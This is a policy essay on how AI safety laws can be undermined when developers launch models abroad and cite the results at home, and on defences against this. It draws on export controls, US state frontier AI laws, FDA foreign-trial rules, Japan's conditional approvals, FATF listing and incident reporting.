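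A second control applies to computing power. Chinese AI companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

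The chip rule shows that a government can influence training in a country where its safety laws have no force, as long as the trainer needs hardware the government controls. But the rule depends on who the customer is, regardless of how dangerous the model is, so a company from B with no Chinese customers could train an untested model on the same chips without breaking the rule.

Export controls have other weaknesses as a safety measure. They generally exempt software that is already freely available, so they offer little help once a developer has published a model's weights. They also give officials wide discretion, so an administration that wanted the world to use American AI could license a launch that a state legislature hoped to prevent.

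### Whether a company has to give up the market

The usual reply to fears about offshore launches is that large markets are too valuable to leave. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the American population. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have become a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* makes a similar argument based on New York's economic influence.

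This argument is convincing for duties to publish and report, which cost little to meet. A company would also have trouble keeping a general-purpose model out of one state while selling it in others. Americans, for example, still got onto Polymarket for years after the site officially barred them.

The argument fails when a rule requires approval. A company waiting eighteen months for a licence earns nothing from the new model at home in that time, whether or not it launches elsewhere. Selling in B therefore costs it no home revenue, and a larger home market gives it more reason to campaign for earlier approval. If success in B could bring approval forward by six months, and the model would earn $1 billion a year at home, the campaign would be worth up to $500 million.

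A developer could also stay in a market while escaping some of its rules. The first version of the RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The final version does not, as MultiState notes. A developer could keep its largest model in B, train a smaller copy there with less than 10²⁶ calculations, and sell only the copy in New York. The act would cover neither, since the large model never operates in the state and the small one is below the threshold. Setting up a small subsidiary would work less well, because all three state laws include the revenue of affiliated companies in their tests for whether a developer is large.

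A company might also break the rule and pay the fine. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion a year. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations, and Illinois charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $60 million for the same company, so paying the fine is much less attractive in Europe.

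## Ways to make AI safety rules withstand the route

No safety law described so far would stop a company from launching in country B and advertising the results in country A. A government that wants to keep a sound rule therefore has to prepare for the campaign against it. It can change what triggers the rule, what evidence counts against it, how quickly officials can drop it and how much voters know about the harm it prevents. It can also give companies a reason to stay, or work with other governments so fewer places will host the launch.

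### Duties that follow the product to market

A rule that covers everything on sale in A, wherever the company built it, removes the simplest reason for moving abroad. EU vehicle law works this way, so Tesla could not escape the driver-assistance standard by developing its software in America and had to ask for an exemption. A rule can also cover products that cause harm in A, even if nobody sold them there.

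Governments can enforce such duties most easily against the businesses that deploy AI. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish "developer states", where companies build general-purpose models, from "deployer states", where businesses only adapt them. They expect many small and medium-sized companies to sell adapted products. A regulator needs no help from abroad to punish a local company that breaks the rules, and competitors that obey them have a reason to want it punished.

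This protects customers in A but does not stop a launch in B. But if the company later wants to sell in A, it has to apply to A's regulator, which can refuse to consider the application until the company opens its foreign records.

Such rules are riskier for small countries than for large ones, because a supplier loses little by staying out of a small market. Even the EU had to wait for products from Apple and Google. A company can also officially bar customers in A but do little to keep them out, as Americans' continued use of Polymarket showed. The law could therefore count the people in A who actually use the product, regardless of the company's terms of service.

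### Deciding in advance what foreign evidence must contain

The FDA already has a rule, 21 CFR 312.120, for when it will accept results from drug studies run abroad without an investigational new drug application (IND). A company normally needs an IND to test a new drug on people in the United States, but not in another country. The text in LegalFix's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND* requires researchers to design and conduct the study well and follow good clinical practice, a standard for running and documenting trials. An independent ethics committee must approve the study before it starts, and participants must normally give informed consent. The FDA must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site.

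The company has to submit the protocol, the results, the investigators' qualifications and details of any incentives it offered participants. To be used as evidence that the drug works, the study must be "adequate and well controlled". Each of the main requirements has an equivalent for AI.

| FDA requirement | Equivalent for an AI system launched abroad | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed results, with case records on request | A register of every use, opened before the launch | Only the people who did well tell their stories |
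| Monitoring and accurate reporting | Follow-up of users, with deadlines for reporting injuries and security breaches | Harm appears after the customer has gone home |
| A well-controlled study | A comparison group, chosen at random where possible | Some users would have done well anyway |
| A description of the drug's components and formulation | A record of the model version, its settings and its safeguards | The company sells a different version at home |
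| On-site inspection | Access to logs and staff in B | The regulator has only the company's word |

The AI register would have to cover more than the drug rule does. The FDA's rule applies to studies, so a clinic could run one careful trial of 200 patients and leave out 4,000 paying customers. A company could also launch in ten countries and submit only the best result. If a useless product has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial in any one country, it has about a 22 per cent chance of looking beneficial in at least one of ten. A could prevent this by requiring companies to register every launch beforehand and submit the results of each.

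Before the launch, the regulator should also announce the rate of harm that the evidence must rule out, so that neither it nor the company can adjust the rate to suit the results. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 independent uses without a case of harm.

A strict standard would exclude some honest evidence, particularly from hospitals that cannot afford elaborate records. The FDA's rule allows for this by letting the agency waive requirements when that serves public health. The agency will also examine data from a study that fails the conditions, so it can still learn of a danger, but it will not accept the study as support for approval.

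Companies that cannot meet an evidence standard may try to change it. The FDA once required foreign studies to follow the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical research, or local law if that protected participants better. The agency later replaced this requirement with good clinical practice (Federal Register, 2008). Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports complaints from health advocates that the change weakened ethical protections. Few voters would notice an amendment like this. A company can also appeal to the legislature, which can write a weaker standard into law, as Montana's did when it let clinics rely on a safety record from abroad.

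### A supervised path at home

Companies have less to gain from going abroad if they can test a product at home under supervision. The EU's regulatory sandboxes allow this for AI, but Japan has a longer record with a similar approach in regenerative medicine, which treats patients with cells or genes. Since 2014, Japan has let companies sell some of these treatments before proving that they work.

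PMDA, Japan's medicines regulator, quotes the three-part legal test in its guidance. The product must vary from one batch or patient to another, as living cells do. The evidence must predict that it will work. There must be no reason to expect side effects bad enough to make it worthless. Approval lasts up to seven years, during which the company collects data from patients and applies again for full approval.

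One of the first products was HeartSheet, a patch of a patient's own muscle cells that surgeons attach to a failing heart. In *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) report that HeartSheet's conditional approval in 2015 was based on results from seven patients. The share of blood their hearts pumped out with each beat was unchanged in five and had fallen in two. National health insurance covered the treatment, which cost about $99,000.

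The manufacturer, Terumo, had five years to compare 60 patients with 120 controls. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*, and the government gave it three more years. Patients paid part of the cost, so they helped fund the company's research.

PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) shows how misleading HeartSheet's results could have been without careful comparison. Six months after the operation, about 67 per cent of HeartSheet patients had mild symptoms or none, compared with 29 per cent of the control group. Fewer HeartSheet patients had died (20 per cent against 28 per cent), but they were on average ten years younger. After adjusting for age and other differences, the death rates were 26 per cent for HeartSheet and 22 per cent for the controls. The HeartSheet patients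 also knew they had had the operation, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms, and their hearts pumped no better than the controls'.

The adjusted rate of death from heart disease was 1.9 times as high with HeartSheet, although chance could explain the difference. Japan refused full approval in July 2024, nearly nine years after sales became legal, and Terumo stopped selling the product. Hakariya and colleagues think the refusal was scientifically fair but question whether HeartSheet should have received conditional approval.

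Another product, Stemirac, had a better outcome. It uses stem cells from a patient's own bone marrow to treat spinal cord injuries. In *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that 12 of the 13 patients in the original trial improved by at least one grade on a standard scale. The trial had no control group, and some people partly recover without the cells. After conditional approval, the manufacturer compared 90 patients with 179 controls. A government committee endorsed the product in October 2026, and Pharma Japan reported full approval on 17 November.

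The committee met in private, and the health minister announced its decision before the ministry had published the comparison. The minister spoke instead about patients who could walk again. The data may well be good, but the public heard the testimonials first, as it does after an offshore launch.

Of eight conditionally approved products, only Stemirac has won full approval. HeartSheet failed, and the maker of the gene therapy Collategene withdrew its application after patient data did not reproduce the earlier trial results. The other five are still under evaluation. Japan conditionally approved two of them in March 2026, and JST's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026) describes these two as the world's first treatments of their kind.

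A company can exploit such a scheme by recruiting trial patients slowly, since it keeps selling while the evidence is incomplete. Hakariya and colleagues suggest starting the confirming trial before conditional approval, as sometimes happens in the United States. Japan has also made the waiting period less profitable. According to headlines in Pharma Japan's *It's Time to Review Conditional Approval System for Regenerative Medicines*, in November 2025 the council that sets medical prices backed halving the profit allowance for these products, and an industry group later warned that this could discourage research.

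For AI, the expiry date is the most useful part of Japan's scheme, because it makes the company justify keeping the product on the market. Japan could withdraw HeartSheet easily because few people had used it. Withdrawing a chatbot with ten million users would be much harder, so an AI scheme should also limit the number of users until the company has produced the required evidence. It should not allow the company to publish the model's weights, because they can't be recalled if the approval expires.

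### Slowing down repeal

A patient's story can raise the political pressure against a rule overnight, but the effect may not last. Suppose a government believes its rule prevents harm (H) of 100, while the benefit people lose (L) is 70 and the political pressure to drop the rule (C) is 10. The rule stands because L plus C is 80, which is less than H. Then a newspaper reports a remarkable recovery in B, and C rises by 50. L plus C is now 130, so a legislature that votes that week will drop the rule.

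If the extra pressure halves every three months, about 3 of the 50 remains after a year. L plus C is then 83, so the rule survives a later vote. Suppose good data from B had also raised L to 110. That increase does not fade, so the legislature still drops the rule after a year. The public loses 10 from the delay, the difference between L and H for that year.

Independent regulators can provide some of this delay. Dutch and Norwegian officials could ignore emails from Tesla owners because they did not have to win elections. But formal independence was not enough at the CFTC, where a president could change the policy by appointing one person to a commission with four empty seats. A law could prevent this by requiring the votes of at least three commissioners for any relaxation of the rules.

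A high voting threshold can also improve the product. While Tesla was trying to win enough votes for EU approval, it reduced how far its cars could exceed the speed limit. A legislature usually cannot bind itself to such a threshold, because a later majority can repeal the threshold along with the rule. The threshold would have to be set in a constitution or, in some American states, by a ballot measure.

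Companies can also make rules they favor hard to repeal. In 2020, ride-hailing and delivery companies funded Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that lets them treat drivers as contractors and that the legislature can amend only with a seven-eighths majority. Campaigners who want safety rules that are hard to repeal should expect industry to use the same method for some rules of its own.

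Scheduled reviews can slow repeal without ruling it out. The American Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years with advice from independent scientists. The agency has often missed the deadline, and campaigners have had to sue. Texas has postponed reporting under its stem-cell law, which leaves legislators with little to review.

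A review of an AI safety rule should have a date, a budget and published criteria, such as the harm rate that foreign evidence must rule out. The law must also settle what happens if the review is late. If the rule lapsed automatically, a company could end it by obstructing the review, but if the rule continued, the regulator could stall. It would be safer to keep the rule in force and let the company ask a court to order a decision.

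Even when repeal is slow, a company can ask a higher level of government to override the rule, as Uber did in Texas, or persuade an agency not to enforce it. The procedure for repeal should therefore also cover exemptions and promises of leniency.

### Agreements between countries

The route depends on a country willing to host the deployment, and other governments can discourage hosting by restricting trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum safety rules and show that it could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

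In one version of the proposal, a certified country would license three things:

- the development and release of models above a computing threshold, with 10²⁴ calculations as an example, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws;
- companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

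If B hosted an untested model, it would gain the company's taxes and jobs but could lose its certificate, which would cut off every AI company in B from the members' markets. B's other AI companies would therefore have a reason to oppose the launch.

International agreements often fail because each government hopes another will take on the burden of punishing offenders. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Members would then have the bans in their own law from the start, and a government would need to make a political effort to avoid enforcing them. They concede that if one key market left, others could follow in turn. Powerful countries also have different interests, and some might use inspections to learn their rivals' secrets.

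One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, describes the lists as of October 2026. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix weaknesses under closer monitoring. The black list contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to examine business with all three more closely and to take further measures against North Korea and Iran, such as closing branches of North Korean banks.

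Researchers disagree about why the lists matter. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks and investors may restrict money to listed countries, which gives governments a reason to comply. A talk at UCLA on a book about the black list describes slower payments and higher costs. However, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports statistical results that cast doubt on this explanation. Banks already consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients, so a country's listing may add little to what they know.

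Governments might still change their laws because they believe a listing will hurt them. FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia from the grey list in June after they completed their plans and inspectors visited. Iran has not carried out most of its plan since 2016, which suggests listing has little effect on a government that already accepts isolation. An AI list would probably have more influence on a country that wants foreign investment than on one that has chosen to be a haven. It could also hurt people who had no part in the decision. FATF has to remind its members not to cut off whole classes of customers or block humanitarian aid.

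Countries that do not build frontier models could cooperate without a new organisation. Hacker and colleagues think few of these countries, acting alone, can enforce their laws against foreign developers. They recommend that such countries form coalitions in the bodies that write technical standards, where each country's national body usually has one vote. A developer that follows a recognised standard can be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, so a coalition that shapes the standard can influence companies in America and China. But standards take time to write, and late standards have already helped to delay the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems.

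Any of these agreements could fail to cover military work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. A company could therefore deploy a model first for a foreign army, then cite the model's performance when seeking civilian approval at home. The army's records would probably be secret, so the home regulator should disregard such claims unless it can inspect the evidence.

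### Making prevented harm visible

When a safety rule prevents an accident, there is no accident to report. A regulator can make some of the prevented harm visible by publishing the faults found in pre-release testing and what the company did about them.

Suppose A's regulator reviews 50 AI systems in three years and finds a dangerous fault in four of them. It estimates that each fault would have had a 25 per cent chance of causing $200 million of damage before anyone noticed. The reviews would then have prevented an expected $200 million of damage, or about $67 million a year. The 25 per cent is a judgement, so the regulator should publish its reasoning and a range. At 5 per cent, the expected damage prevented falls to about $13 million a year, and the rule might not be worth keeping.

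Incident reports provide better evidence for such estimates. The federal investigation of Elaine Herzberg's death identified what had failed in Uber's test car, and mandatory crash reports let outsiders check much of Waymo's safety record. Focus groups found a real AI incident more convincing than predictions of disaster, so incident reports may also help maintain public support for a rule.

Publishing a detailed report of a fault can show criminals how to exploit it, and a company that must publish every problem it finds may search less carefully. Regulators can delay publishing the technical details and penalise concealment more heavily than the fault itself. Independent audits help, provided the auditor examines the system as well as the paperwork.

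A company could also define "incident" narrowly or keep its riskiest work in a country that demands no reports. In response, A could require any company that sells there to report serious incidents anywhere in the world, including those involving products it does not yet sell in A. The company could still hide an accident in B, but doing so would risk its existing business in A.

### How the earlier cases might have gone

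The table gives a judgement on whether each measure would have changed the result in four of the earlier cases.

| Measure | Texas stem-cell law | Montana licensing law | Polymarket's return | Tesla in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties tied to the market | No, the federal rule already covered sales | No, for the same reason | No, such a rule existed and Americans evaded it | Already in place |
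| Standard for foreign evidence | Unlikely, supporters relied little on results from abroad | Yes, it could have blocked weak foreign safety records | No, it returned by buying a licensed exchange | Perhaps, by forcing publication of the test data |
| Supervised path | Unlikely, Celltex could have run a trial and kept postponing it | Perhaps, if licences had expired without proof of benefit | Perhaps, an early limited licence might have kept it at home | Already in place, through the exemption |
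| Slower repeal | No, the final votes were unanimous | Yes, the law passed narrowly | Unlikely, the registration rule did not change | Already in place, and it helped win changes to the car |
| Agreement between countries | Unlikely, Mexico's regulator had approved the treatment | Perhaps, through pressure on Honduras | Perhaps, by restricting the offshore platform | No, the United States would have had to restrict Tesla |
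| Incident reports and audits | Unlikely, legislators heard of serious injuries and still passed the law | Perhaps, if reports from foreign clinics had existed | Perhaps, by exposing suspicious trades earlier | Perhaps, by settling some doubts about safety |

Montana is the clearest case in which new safeguards could have changed the outcome. A three-fifths majority requirement might have stopped its 2025 law. An evidence standard would have let the law pass but made it harder for treatments with a foreign safety record to qualify. Texas would probably have passed its law under any of these measures, because almost every legislator supported it.

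Tesla's case is the best evidence that such measures work in practice, because Europe already had three of them. European drivers still got the system, but in a more cautious version. The main weakness was that the Dutch regulator did not publish its test results.

Polymarket came back by complying with the rule, so its return would have been hard to prevent, and perhaps nobody should have tried. Slower procedures would have made more difference to the CFTC's decision on perpetual futures.

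### When the protected rule is wrong

The strongest objection to these measures is that a government may use them to protect a bad rule. If a banned scanning system would find cancers that doctors miss, more people will die each year it stays banned. Procedures that protect a rule from a misleading campaign also protect it from an honest one. Thierer's complaint that governments add rules more readily than they remove them would apply even more strongly to a rule with special protection.

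The objection is sound against delay alone. Suppose, for example, that 100 products succeed commercially abroad while home rules keep them out. Thirty are better than anything available at home, and the other 70 are useless or harmful.

| How the home government decides | Good products admitted | Bad products admitted |
|---|---|---|
| It gives in to pressure 80 per cent of the time | 24 | 56 |
| It makes repeal slow, and gives in 20 per cent of the time | 6 | 14 |
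| It uses an evidence standard that passes 80 per cent of good products and 10 per cent of bad ones | 24 | 7 |

Slowing repeal keeps out 42 more bad products than giving in to pressure does, but also 18 more good ones. Under both policies, only three in ten admitted products are good. The evidence standard admits as many good products as giving in to pressure does, and far fewer bad ones. Defenders of safety rules can therefore reply that governments should make repeal hard for campaigns that offer only testimonials and easy for those that offer complete data.

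The reply depends on a regulator that is willing to accept favorable evidence. An official could set a standard that no company can meet, or keep asking for one more study. Published criteria make this harder, especially if the regulator must answer within a fixed time, such as six months, and give its reasons. Scheduled reviews should also estimate the harm the rule causes, because a regulator that publishes only the accidents it prevented gives a selective account. For the scanning system, that means counting the cancers that doctors in A found late and estimating how many the system would have caught earlier.

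Some uncertainty will remain even with good procedures. Japan's scheme gave people with new spinal injuries access to Stemirac years earlier than if they had waited for a full trial. Under the same scheme, other patients had chest surgery for HeartSheet, which brought no proven benefit. Japan could not know which treatment would succeed when it conditionally approved them.

### Mistakes a government can and cannot reverse

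How much proof a government should demand depends partly on whether it can reverse a mistake. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years. A bad one causes harm of 20 a year, but the government discovers this after one year and withdraws it. The expected value of allowing the product is half of 100 minus half of 20, which is 40, so the government should allow it.

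Now suppose nobody can withdraw the product. If it is bad, the harm continues for ten years and reaches 200. The expected value is half of 100 minus half of 200, or minus 50. The product and the odds are the same, but the government should refuse until it has better evidence.

A scanning system is close to the first case. A death from a missed cancer can't be undone, but a hospital can switch the system off before it misses more. If clinics in B keep complete records, A can easily learn from them and then try the system on a limited number of patients at home. Long delays and high voting thresholds would do more harm than good here.

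A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to the second case if its developer publishes the weights. A year without an attack in B would not show the model was safe, and A's own rule would not keep copies out of A. For this kind of harm, A needs to have an agreement with B, or control over something the developer needs, before the launch. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still cut off access, so a government can allow a supervised trial with much less risk.
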